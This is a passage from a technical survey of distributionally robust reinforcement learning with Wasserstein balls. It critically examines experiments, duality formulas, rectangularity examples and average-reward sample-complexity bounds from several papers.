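Neufeld and Sester test the algorithm on a game with ten coins. The state is the number of heads in the last throw. The agent can bet that the next number will be strictly higher, bet that it will be strictly lower, or sit out. A correct bet wins \$1, and a wrong one, including a tie, loses \$1. The nominal law is Bin(10, 0.5), that of ten fair coins, and the experiment uses $p=1$ and $\gamma=0.45$. After 50,000 training steps, the policies are as follows.

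| Policy | Bets on a rise after | Bets on a fall after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0 to 4 heads | 6 to 10 heads |
| Radius 0.5 | 0 to 2 heads | 8 to 10 heads |
| Radius 1 | 0 or 1 head | 9 or 10 heads |
| Radius 2 | never | never |

A hand calculation agrees with the table. Bets do not affect the coins, so later rounds barely matter. The worst law for a bet on a rise turns as many wins as possible into ties or losses. After one head, a fair throw wins the bet with probability 0.99. With a budget of 1, the worst law moves all the probability of two, three and four heads, and a little of the probability of five, onto one head. The chance of winning drops to 0.60, and the bet is still worth about 0.19. After two heads, the same budget cuts the chance of winning from 0.95 to 0.47, so the agent does not bet.

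Neufeld and Sester then play 100,000 rounds with each policy, using coins of various biases. The table gives the total profit in dollars. The results for coins biased towards heads are nearly the mirror image.

| True probability of heads | Ordinary | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35,082 | 9,920 | 2,050 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 22,892 | 13,323 | 4,387 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1,567 | 16,491 | 11,091 | 0 |
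| 0.2 | −18,438 | 4,554 | 15,201 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −31,386 | −24,728 | −8,174 | 0 |

They attribute the pattern to coverage, since a larger ball contains more of the laws in the test. The results do not support this explanation. The $W_1$ distance between Bin(10, 0.5) and Bin(10, $q$) is $10\,|q-0.5|$, so the ball of radius 1 contains the binomial laws with a heads probability between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4, on the edge of the ball, the ordinary policy earns five times as much as the radius-1 policy. The radius-1 policy does best at 0.2, which is at a distance of 3, so its guarantee does not apply there. The ball of radius 2 contains the law with probability 0.3, but the radius-2 policy earns nothing under that law, while the radius-0.5 policy earns 16,491.

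Neither result contradicts the theory. A robust policy has the highest minimum over the ball, but another policy may do better under a particular law. The law that sets the minimum need not be binomial. For example, the ball contains a law that differs from the fair-coin law by moving all the probability of five and six heads, and almost all of that of seven, onto four. This move uses a budget of exactly 1, and four heads now come up 77% of the time. The ordinary policy bets on a rise after four heads, so over 100,000 rounds under this law it would lose about \$50,000, while the radius-1 policy would earn about \$2,100. No set of ten independent coins follows this law, but the robust agent gives up most of its profit on real coins to be safe from it.

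The radius-1 policy gains at 0.2 because the number of heads then clusters around two. The ordinary policy keeps betting on a rise after two, three or four heads, when a rise has become unlikely, while the radius-1 policy bets on a rise only after zero or one, when it is still more likely than not. Rounds with zero or one heads also make up 38% of the total instead of 1%, so the radius-1 policy bets much more often. Its caution suited this kind of error, but a different departure from the nominal law at the same distance could have hurt it.

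An agent that believes the coin tosses are independent but is unsure of their bias would do better with a smaller ambiguity set. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (Sester and Decker, 2024) gives a robust Q-learning algorithm for a finite list of candidate laws. If the list contained only the binomials with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the robust policy would bet after zero to three heads and after seven to ten. If the true probability were 0.4, this policy would earn about \$22,300 over 100,000 rounds, nearly as much as the ordinary policy and five times as much as the robust policy for the Wasserstein ball.

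### Inventory and share prices

A second experiment uses an inventory problem from Liu and colleagues. A shop chooses how many goods to order and pays for ordering and for holding stock. Demand is uniformly distributed under the nominal law. With $x$ goods in stock, the three policies order as follows.

| Policy | Order |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | up to 8 if $x\le2$ |
| Kullback-Leibler | up to 7 if $x\le4$ |
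| Wasserstein, radius 1 | up to 8 if $x\le1$; 5 goods if $x$ is 2 or 3 |

Neufeld and Sester run the policies for 100,000 steps under a demand law perturbed according to a parameter $m$. The Wasserstein policy has lower costs than the Kullback-Leibler policy for every value of $m$ they consider except 5 and 6.

The experiment is weak evidence about the two distances. A Wasserstein radius and a Kullback-Leibler radius are in different units, so one policy may be more cautious than the other, and a fair comparison would tune both radii. Uniform demand also gives every level a positive probability, so the experiment hardly tests the main weakness of Kullback-Leibler balls, which is that they ignore outcomes absent from the data.

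The third experiment predicts daily returns of Apple shares. Each return falls into one of four classes, coded $-2$, $-1$, 1 and 2, with 1% as the boundary between small and large moves. The state is the list of the last five classes, and the agent earns 1 for each correct prediction of the next class. Four of the five entries in the next state are already known, so Neufeld and Sester set the transport cost to infinity for any change to them. The worst-case law can then differ from the nominal law only in the distribution of the new return. The convergence theorem also covers this case. The nominal law comes from 2,200 returns between January 2010 and September 2018, and the radius is 0.1.

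On about 100 later trading days, the robust policy predicts 28.72% of the classes correctly, compared with 23.40% for the ordinary policy and 21.27% for a rule that always predicts $-1$, the most common class in training. These shares correspond to 27, 22 and 20 correct predictions out of 94. Random guessing among four classes would get about 23 or 24 right, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the robust policy's lead of five over the ordinary policy could easily be due to chance.

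There is also little reason to expect a lead in this problem, because every class has a neighbour at distance 1. Whichever class the agent predicts, the worst-case distribution can move 0.1 of probability from it to that neighbour. Looking one step ahead, all serious candidates therefore lose the same 0.1 and their order stays the same. The Wasserstein ball can change a prediction only through the values of later states, when two classes are nearly tied. Near ties are common because the data contain only about nine past cases for each pattern of four returns. But training visits each of the 4,096 state-action pairs only about twelve times on average, so noise in the Q-values could also decide many of these ties.

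### A bound on the price of robustness

How much can the agent lose by planning for the worst? Neufeld and Sester (2023), in *Bounding the Difference between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, compare the robust value $V$ with $V^{\text{true}}$, the best value an agent could achieve if it knew the true law. Suppose the true law lies in the ball for every state and action. Let $L_r$ be the Lipschitz constant of the reward, and $L_P$ that of the true law, so that changing the state and action by a total distance of 1 shifts the next-state law by at most $L_P$ in Wasserstein distance. If $\gamma L_P<1$, then in every state

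$$0\le V^{\text{true}}-V\ \le\ 2L_r\,\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma)\sum_{i=0}^\infty\gamma^i\sum_{j=0}^iL_P^{\,j}\;=\;\frac{2L_r\,\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_P)}.$$

The proof first uses the condition $\gamma L_P<1$ to show that the true value function is Lipschitz. It follows that replacing the true law with the worst one lowers the expected payoff of a step by at most a constant times the distance between the two laws. Two laws in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can be $2\varepsilon$ apart, which is why the bound has a factor of 2. If the nominal law equals the true law, the worst law is at most $\varepsilon$ away and the bound halves.

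The true return of the robust policy lies between $V$ and $V^{\text{true}}$, so the formula also bounds the return the agent loses by using that policy. The bound is linear in the radius and does not explicitly contain the dimension of the state space, but the dimension affects the radius needed to contain the true law.

In the coin game the bound is very loose. The law does not depend on the state or the bet, so $L_P=0$, and $L_r=2$ because one more head can turn a tie into a win. With fair coins and a radius of 1, the bound is $2\times1.45/0.55\approx5.3$. But no policy can be worth more than $1/0.55\approx1.8$, and the actual gap after five heads is about 0.29. (Neufeld and Sester's illustration is a version of the game in which the player loses nothing on a tie, so $L_r=1$.) With $\gamma=0.9$ and $L_P=L_r=1$, the bound is $380\,\varepsilon$, close to the $400\,\varepsilon$ that Ramani's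 formula gave for disturbances.

### Planning with a simulator

Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method used in programs that play Go and chess, searches only the states that can follow from the current one, whereas Q-learning fills in a table for the whole state space. It simulates many sequences of actions and outcomes, stores them as a tree, and runs more simulations on the branches that look promising. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) add a robust backup to this search.

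For each state and action in the tree, Dam and colleagues' algorithm counts how often the simulator has produced each next state. These frequencies form the centre of the ambiguity set, and a dual formula gives the worst-case value over it. The value of a state is then a power mean of its action values, which favours high values and weights each action by how often the search has tried it. Unlike in robust Q-learning, the agent needs no list of nominal probabilities in advance, but it does build a model as it goes. Dam and colleagues prove that, with suitable exploration settings, the expected estimate at the root approaches the robust value of the depth-limited problem at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ in the number of simulations $n$, the same rate as ordinary tree search. They cannot say how the constant depends on the number of states, the number of actions or the depth.

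For Wasserstein balls, the result requires bounded rewards, finitely many next states, a finite largest transport cost $B$ and a positive budget. The proof has to show that the dual value computed from frequencies is close to the one for the simulator's true law, at every multiplier that could be optimal. If payoffs lie between 0 and $h_{\max}$, the worst-case value is at least 0, while the dual expression at $\lambda$ is at most $h_{\max}-\lambda\rho$, because each state can stay where it is. The best multiplier is therefore at most $h_{\max}/\rho$, which is a finite limit only if $\rho>0$. A finite $B$ ensures that a small change in $\lambda$ has a small effect, so it is enough to check a finite grid of multipliers. Up to a logarithmic factor, the resulting error is

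$$\frac{h_{\max}\,(B+\rho)}{\rho\,\sqrt n}.$$

This grows without limit as the budget shrinks, although a smaller budget brings the problem closer to ordinary averaging. The growth is an artefact of the proof, which allows the penalised minimum to be as large as $h_{\max}(B+\rho)/\rho$. Since staying put incurs no penalty, the minimum never exceeds $h_{\max}$. If the proof used $h_{\max}$ instead, the budget would appear only in the logarithm.

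Dam and colleagues test the planner on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole. When the planner assumes a slip probability of 0.3 and the real one is 0.1, the Wasserstein version reaches the goal in 58% of runs and the ordinary version in 15%. When the assumed probability of 0.3 is correct, the figures are 32% and 10%. Robustness cannot explain this second gap, because an ordinary planner with a correct model would do at least as well as any other if it searched well enough, so it must have been searching badly. When both versions plan as though the ice were never slippery and the real slip probability is still 0.3, the ordinary one succeeds in 71% of runs and the Wasserstein one in 72%. Much of the reported advantage therefore seems to come from how the search behaves with 4,000 simulations on a noisy model. The evidence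 for robustness is clearer when the planners assume no slips and the real slip probability is 0.5, since the Wasserstein version then succeeds in 45% of runs and the ordinary one in 34%.

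## When actions share one ball, and when the horizon is a long-run average

The dual identity gives the exact worst case of a single step. Even when the identity is exact in every state, a recursion built from these steps may not solve the whole decision problem. Whether it does depends on how the adversary's choices are linked across actions, states and periods.

### One multiplier for a whole state

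Suppose all the actions in a state share one transport budget $\rho$. The agent takes action $a$, which has nominal law $\hat P_a$ and payoff $h_a(s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')$, with probability $\pi(a)$. The adversary knows $\pi$ but not the action drawn, and may choose any laws $P_a$ with $\sum_a\mathrm{OT}_c(\hat P_a,P_a)\le\rho$.

Take one coupling $\Gamma_a$ per action and charge $\lambda$ for each unit of transport above the budget. The adversary then minimises

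$$-\lambda\rho+\sum_a\mathbb{E}_{(\hat s,s')\sim\Gamma_a}\big[\pi(a)\,h_a(s')+\lambda\,c(\hat s,s')\big].$$

Only the budget linked the actions to each other, so every nominal next state of every action now has its own search. The worst case is

$$\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\rho+\sum_a\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat P_a}\Big[\inf_{s'}\big(\pi(a)\,h_a(s')+\lambda\,c(\hat s,s')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The state has a single $\lambda$, and the policy's probabilities appear inside the inner infimum. With separate budgets, each action would have its own $\lambda_a$, and $\pi(a)$ would stay outside the infimum.

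Equality follows from the single-ball theorem, under the same conditions. We treat each pair of an action and a next state as one point, give each of the $|A|$ actions weight $1/|A|$, and forbid moving probability from one action to another. With payoff $|A|\,\pi(a)h_a(s')$ and budget $\rho/|A|$, the single-ball dual is the formula above, up to a rescaling of $\lambda$.

Factoring $\pi(a)$ out of the infimum shows that the adversary in effect faces a penalty of $\lambda/\pi(a)$ per unit for disturbing action $a$, so the penalty is larger for actions that the agent rarely takes.

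The expression in braces is jointly concave in $\pi$ and $\lambda$, as in Yang's air-conditioning model. With $n$ next states, the agent can find both by solving one linear program,

$$\max_{\pi,\ \lambda\ge0,\ u}\ -\lambda\rho+\sum_{a,i}\hat P_a(i)\,u_{a,i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_{a,i}\le\pi(a)h_a(j)+\lambda c_{ij}\ \text{ for all } a,i,j,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over probability distributions on the actions.

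### When mixing pays

Suppose two actions both lead to a next state worth 4, a state worth 0 lies at distance 1, and the shared budget is 0.3. The dual expression is

$$-0.3\lambda+\min(4\pi(1),\lambda)+\min(4\pi(2),\lambda).$$

Let $m$ be the larger of the two probabilities. The expression is largest at $\lambda=4m$, so the policy guarantees $4-1.2m$. A deterministic policy has $m=1$ and guarantees 2.8, at $\lambda=4$. An even mixture guarantees 3.4, at $\lambda=2$, because whichever action the adversary disturbs, the agent takes it only half the time. With a separate budget of 0.3 for each action, the adversary can use the full 0.3 on each, and every policy guarantees 2.8.

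The comparison gives the adversary twice the total budget when the budgets are separate. In *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and Si (2026) instead let the shared budget grow with the number of actions. For the $\ell$-Wasserstein distance and a radius $\delta$, their constraint is $\sum_aW_\ell(\hat P_a,P_a)^\ell\le|A|\delta^\ell$. In the example this allows a total of 0.6, so the even mixture secures 2.8 and a deterministic policy only 1.6. This shared set contains every combination that separate balls of radius $\delta$ allow, so sharing can lower the robust value but cannot raise it.

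Return to the budget of 0.3, and let the second action lead to a state worth 3, also at distance 1 from the state worth 0. An agent that takes the first action with probability $m$ secures

$$3+m-0.3\max\big(4m,\ 3(1-m)\big).$$

The maximum is about 2.91, at $m=3/7$. The agent takes the better action less than half the time because this makes the two actions equally attractive targets. Always taking the first action guarantees 2.8, and always taking the second guarantees 2.1.

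Mixing stops helping when the second action is poor enough. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary uses its whole budget on that action, and the second action keeps its nominal value. If that value is at most 2.8, no mixture can earn more than 2.8 against the resulting transition law, so always taking the first action is optimal.

Randomising can also be hard to defend in practice. Grand-Clément's notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of medical treatment, where a random choice would be hard to explain to practitioners.

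### A model fixed in advance or an adversary that reacts

Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare two problems over a finite horizon, with finitely many states and actions. Each stage has a set of transition laws. In the game formulation, the adversary picks a law from the set after it sees the current state. In the static formulation, it fixes one law for each stage before the process starts. (Li and Shapiro minimise costs, so inf and sup trade places.)

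The robust recursion always solves the game. Against a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the transition laws, so the usual Bellman equation applies even without rectangularity. The static adversary has fewer options, so the agent's worst-case payoff is at least as high in the static problem as in the game. Li and Shapiro prove that the two are equal if, for every policy and at every stage, a single law is the worst one from all states.

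An example from Grand-Clément's notes shows how they can differ. A process has two states and one action, and it earns 1 in each period that it stays in the same state. One transition law sends both states to state 0, another sends both to state 1, and the ambiguity set consists of their mixtures. An adversary that sees the current state always sends the process to the other state, so the reward is always zero.

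Suppose instead that a fair coin decides the first state and the adversary must choose its laws in advance. It cannot know which law will move the process, so the first reward averages ½. After that, it can hold the reward to zero by alternating the two laws. An adversary that must use the same law in every period is weaker still. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a known first state, the agent's return under the worst such law is about 4.99 out of a possible 10.

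When the uncertainty set is rectangular by state, the game and the static problem do not differ, because the worst choices for the separate states combine into one law that belongs to the set. The set has this property when each state has its own budget, shared by the actions in that state.

For rectangular sets, convexity is enough to ensure that it doesn't matter whether the agent commits to a policy first or the adversary commits to a law first. Without convexity, the order can matter. In an example from Li and Shapiro, two actions reach a good state, worth 1, with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, and otherwise reach a bad state, worth 0. The adversary must choose $q$ from $[0,¼]$ or $[¾,1]$. If the agent commits first, it can guarantee only ½, by mixing evenly. If the adversary commits first, the agent picks the better action and gets at least ¾. If $q=½$ is also allowed, both orders give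 ½.

Li and Shapiro show that when the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular by state, the game and the static problem have the same value in either order of play. This result covers shared Wasserstein balls, which are convex. In the first example with a budget of 0.3, an adversary that commits first moves 0.15 of probability under each action, which again limits the agent to 3.4. Finding this worst law is not enough to find the robust policy. Both actions are equally good against it, but an agent that picks one of them secures only 2.8 once the adversary can respond.

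If a single transition law is worst for every action, a deterministic policy is optimal and convexity is unnecessary. This holds when each action has its own ball, and also for some sets that link the actions. In another of Li and Shapiro's examples, the two actions lead to the bad state with probabilities $p$ and $(1+p)/3$. Both probabilities rise with $p$, so $p=1$ is worst for both. Randomising helps when a law that is worse for one action is better for another, as happens when the actions share one budget.

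If the order of play doesn't matter, the agent also gains nothing from remembering the past against an adversary whose choices depend only on the stage and state. Without convexity, memory can help. If the adversary must choose one of two transition laws and keep it, the agent can infer which one from the outcomes. Grand-Clément gives an example in which every stationary policy does worse than one that learns this way.

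### A budget shared across states or time

When one budget covers the transition laws out of several states, the recursion gives a lower bound on the true worst case. It minimises separately in each state, which lets the adversary use the whole budget in every one.

The following process has no choices and no discounting. State A nominally leads to an end state with reward 10, but the adversary can divert a probability $m_1$ to state C. State C nominally leads to another end state with reward 10, but the adversary can divert a probability $m_2$ to an end state with reward 0. Both diversions have a transport cost of 1 per unit of probability. The adversary can make no other changes and fixes both diversions in advance, subject to $m_1+m_2\le0.3$.

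The expected payoff is $10(1-m_1m_2)$, which is lowest at $m_1=m_2=0.15$, where it equals 9.775. The recursion allows 0.3 in each state and gives 9.1. A single multiplier for the whole problem gives

$$\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\ \inf_{0\le m_1,m_2\le1}\big\{10(1-m_1m_2)+\lambda(m_1+m_2-0.3)\big\}=8.5,$$

at $\lambda=5$. This is a valid lower bound by weak duality, but it is not exact. The proof of equality for one step relied on the expected payoff being linear in the law. Over several steps, the probabilities along a trajectory multiply, so the worst-case value need not be convex in the budget. Here it is $10-2.5\rho^2$ for budgets up to 2, which is concave.

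Neither method is always better. If either diversion alone led to the end state with payoff 0, the expected payoff would be $10(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$ and the true worst case would be 7. The single multiplier would give exactly 7, while the recursion would give 4.9. An agent relying on the recursion would wrongly choose a safe alternative worth 6.

A similar problem arises when the adversary can spread its budget over time. If it can decide as it goes how much to use, the state no longer contains all the relevant information, and an exact recursion must also track the remaining budget. One way to avoid this is to limit the expected transport cost that the adversary incurs along the trajectory. For a fixed policy, the payoff and the cost are then both linear in the expected number of times the process makes each transition, so a single multiplier is exact.

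In the example with state C, this limit is $m_1+m_1m_2\le0.3$, because the second diversion counts toward it only if the process reaches C. The worst case is exactly 8.5, with $m_1=0.15$ and $m_2=1$. The limit now allows the adversary to make a state fail with certainty, as long as the process seldom reaches that state.

Grand-Clément proves that, for a compact convex set of laws, the recursion gives the correct value for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the set is rectangular by state. Some problems with a budget shared across states may still be tractable. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives a dual for balls with one budget for the whole transition law, where the distance is an $L_p$ norm. It notes that known hardness proofs need very large ambiguity sets, and compares a small global budget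 to a knapsack problem with a small capacity, which is much easier to solve. Like the distance in Yang's air-conditioning experiment, $L_p$ norms ignore how far apart the next states are.

Some uncertainty sets link states without forcing the adversary to trade one state off against another, provided rewards depend only on the current state and action. A set is r-rectangular if every next-state law is a combination $\sum_i\kappa_i^{sa}w_i$, with known non-negative weights $\kappa_i^{sa}$ and uncertain factors $w_i$ that the adversary chooses independently. Weather and traffic might be two such factors for a delivery route. The adversary chooses each factor to minimize $\sum_{s'}w_i(s')V(s')$, and because the weights are non-negative, the same choice is worst for every state and action.

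Li and Shapiro show that the game and the static problem then agree, and that a deterministic policy is optimal. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes this policy and the worst factors as an equilibrium, in which the policy is also optimal against those factors when they are known. If each factor is a probability law with its own Wasserstein ball around $\hat w_i$, the dual gives

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_i\kappa_i^{sa}\,\sup_{\lambda_i\ge0}\Big(-\lambda_i\rho_i+\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat w_i}\Big[\inf_{s'}\big(V(s')+\lambda_i c(\hat s,s')\big)\Big]\Big)\Big\}.$$

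Each update needs one multiplier per factor, however many states and actions there are. This does not contradict Grand-Clément's theorem, which requires the recursion to work for all rewards, including those that depend on the next state. With such rewards, a factor that is worst for one action may not be worst for another.

### Long-run average reward

Discounting has so far guaranteed that the recursion converges. At $\gamma=1$ this argument fails, because adding 1 to every guess for $V$ adds exactly 1 to every result, and the error never shrinks. For a process that runs indefinitely, the agent can maximise the long-run average reward per period instead. This average is called the gain, $g$. A second unknown, the bias $u(s)$, measures the advantage of starting in one state over another. With separate balls, the robust Bellman equation becomes

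$$g+u(s)=\max_a\ \inf_{P:\ \mathrm{OT}_c(\hat P_{sa},P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[r(s,a,s')+u(s')\big].$$

The inner minimisation is the familiar one, with $u(s')$ in place of $\gamma V(s')$, so the dual carries over unchanged:

$$g+u(s)=\max_a\ \sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat P_{sa}}\Big[\inf_{s'}\big(r(s,a,s')+u(s')+\lambda\,c(\hat s,s')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

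For actions that share a budget, the formula with $\pi(a)$ inside the infimum carries over in the same way.

The equation has a solution only if the gain is the same from every starting state. For an ordinary decision process, weak communication guarantees this. A process is weakly communicating if its states divide into one group in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, and another that the process eventually leaves for good, whatever the agent does.

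Lu and colleagues extend this to robust problems with finitely many states. For Kullback-Leibler balls, they require the nominal process to be weakly communicating and the radius to be below $\log(1/(1-p_\wedge))$, where $p_\wedge$ is the smallest positive nominal transition probability. With a shared budget, they divide this limit by the number of actions. Ruling out an outcome of probability $p$ requires a divergence of at least $\log(1/(1-p))$, so every transition that is possible under the nominal model remains possible within such a ball. For Wasserstein balls, any positive radius is enough, and the nominal process need not be weakly communicating.

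A short calculation shows why a Wasserstein ball keeps the biases under control. Let $D$ be the largest distance between two states and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a radius $\delta\le D$, the adversary can move a fraction $\eta=(\delta/D)^\ell$ of the probability from anywhere to the state with the lowest bias. Apply the Bellman equation at the state with the highest bias:

$$g+u_{\max}\ \le\ 1+(1-\eta)\,u_{\max}+\eta\,u_{\min}.$$

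Since $g\ge0$, the span $u_{\max}-u_{\min}$ is at most $1/\eta=(D/\delta)^\ell$. Lu and colleagues prove this bound and show that two-state examples attain it.

But a constant gain may not help the agent choose between policies. Suppose the machine again earns 1 a day at full speed, 0.8 at reduced speed and 0 once broken, and every transition law now has a $W_1$ ball of radius 0.02. The adversary breaks the machine with probability 0.02 a day and never lets it recover, so the gain is 0 under every policy. Only the bias distinguishes the two speeds, since before breaking the machine earns an average total of 50 if run at full speed and 40 if run at reduced speed.

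If a broken machine returns to service the next day under the nominal model, the robust gain at full speed is 0.98 and the two biases differ by only 1. The average-reward criterion therefore suits systems that can recover from the failures included in the ball.

### How much data the average needs

Lu and colleagues estimate the gain by solving a discounted problem. The agent draws $n$ next states for every state-action pair from a simulator of the nominal process and centres the balls on the observed frequencies. It then solves the robust problem with discount factor $\gamma_n=1-1/\sqrt n$ and multiplies the values by $1/\sqrt n$ to get the estimate. With 10,000 samples per pair, the discount factor is 0.99. The method does not require knowing the span or $p_\wedge$ in advance.

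Let $L=\log(2|S|^2|A|/\beta)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, and let $n\ge16L/p_\wedge$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, two bounds hold together:

$$\text{error in the gain}\le\frac{16\,\mathrm{Span}(u)\sqrt L}{\sqrt{n\,p_\wedge}},\qquad \text{loss from using the learned policy}\le\frac{151\,\mathrm{Span}(u)\,L}{\sqrt n\,p_\wedge}.$$

The loss is measured in robust average reward, and the analysis assumes a span of at least 1. Up to logarithmic factors, accuracy $\varepsilon$ requires a total of $|S||A|\,\mathrm{Span}(u)^2/(p_\wedge\varepsilon^2)$ samples for the gain and $|S||A|\,\mathrm{Span}(u)^2/(p_\wedge^2\varepsilon^2)$ for the policy. Both rates hold for separate and shared budgets. Replacing the span by its general bound introduces a factor of $(D/\delta)^{2\ell}$, so a smaller ball appears to require more data.

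That bound can be very pessimistic. In state 0 of Lu and colleagues' test problem, the agent earns nothing and moves each period with nominal probability ½ to state 1 or 2, depending on the action. In either of those states the agent can stay and earn 1, or switch to the other and earn 5/6. Every move has distance 1, the order is $\ell=2$ and the radius is 0.1, so with separate balls the adversary can move 0.01 of probability. Solving the Bellman equation by hand gives a gain of 0.98 and a span of 2, while the general bound on the span is 100. Using the general bound would multiply the sample size by 2,500.

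Even with the correct span, guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires about 1.3 million samples per pair for the gain and 1.6 billion for the policy.

In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, earlier guarantees for Wasserstein balls have no factor of $p_\wedge$. The one in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* grows like $|S|^2|A|^2/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor in Lu and colleagues' guarantee may come from using one proof for both Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler balls. But the earlier results assume that the process is irreducible and aperiodic, so that it keeps returning to every state without a fixed period. The test problem violates this assumption because an agent that always stays put never leaves state 1 or state 2 once it gets there.

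Lu and colleagues ran the algorithm on this problem with 10 to 100,000 samples per pair. On logarithmic scales, the error in the gain fell with slopes between $-0.503$ and $-0.464$, close to the predicted $-½$. This match is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears, because the discount factor alone produces such a slope. The estimated gain differs between states by up to the span of the discounted values divided by $\sqrt n$, while the true gain is the same in every state. The largest error is therefore at least half that span divided by $\sqrt n$, even with perfect knowledge of the nominal law. The slopes also concern only the gain, so they do not test the guarantee for the learned policy.
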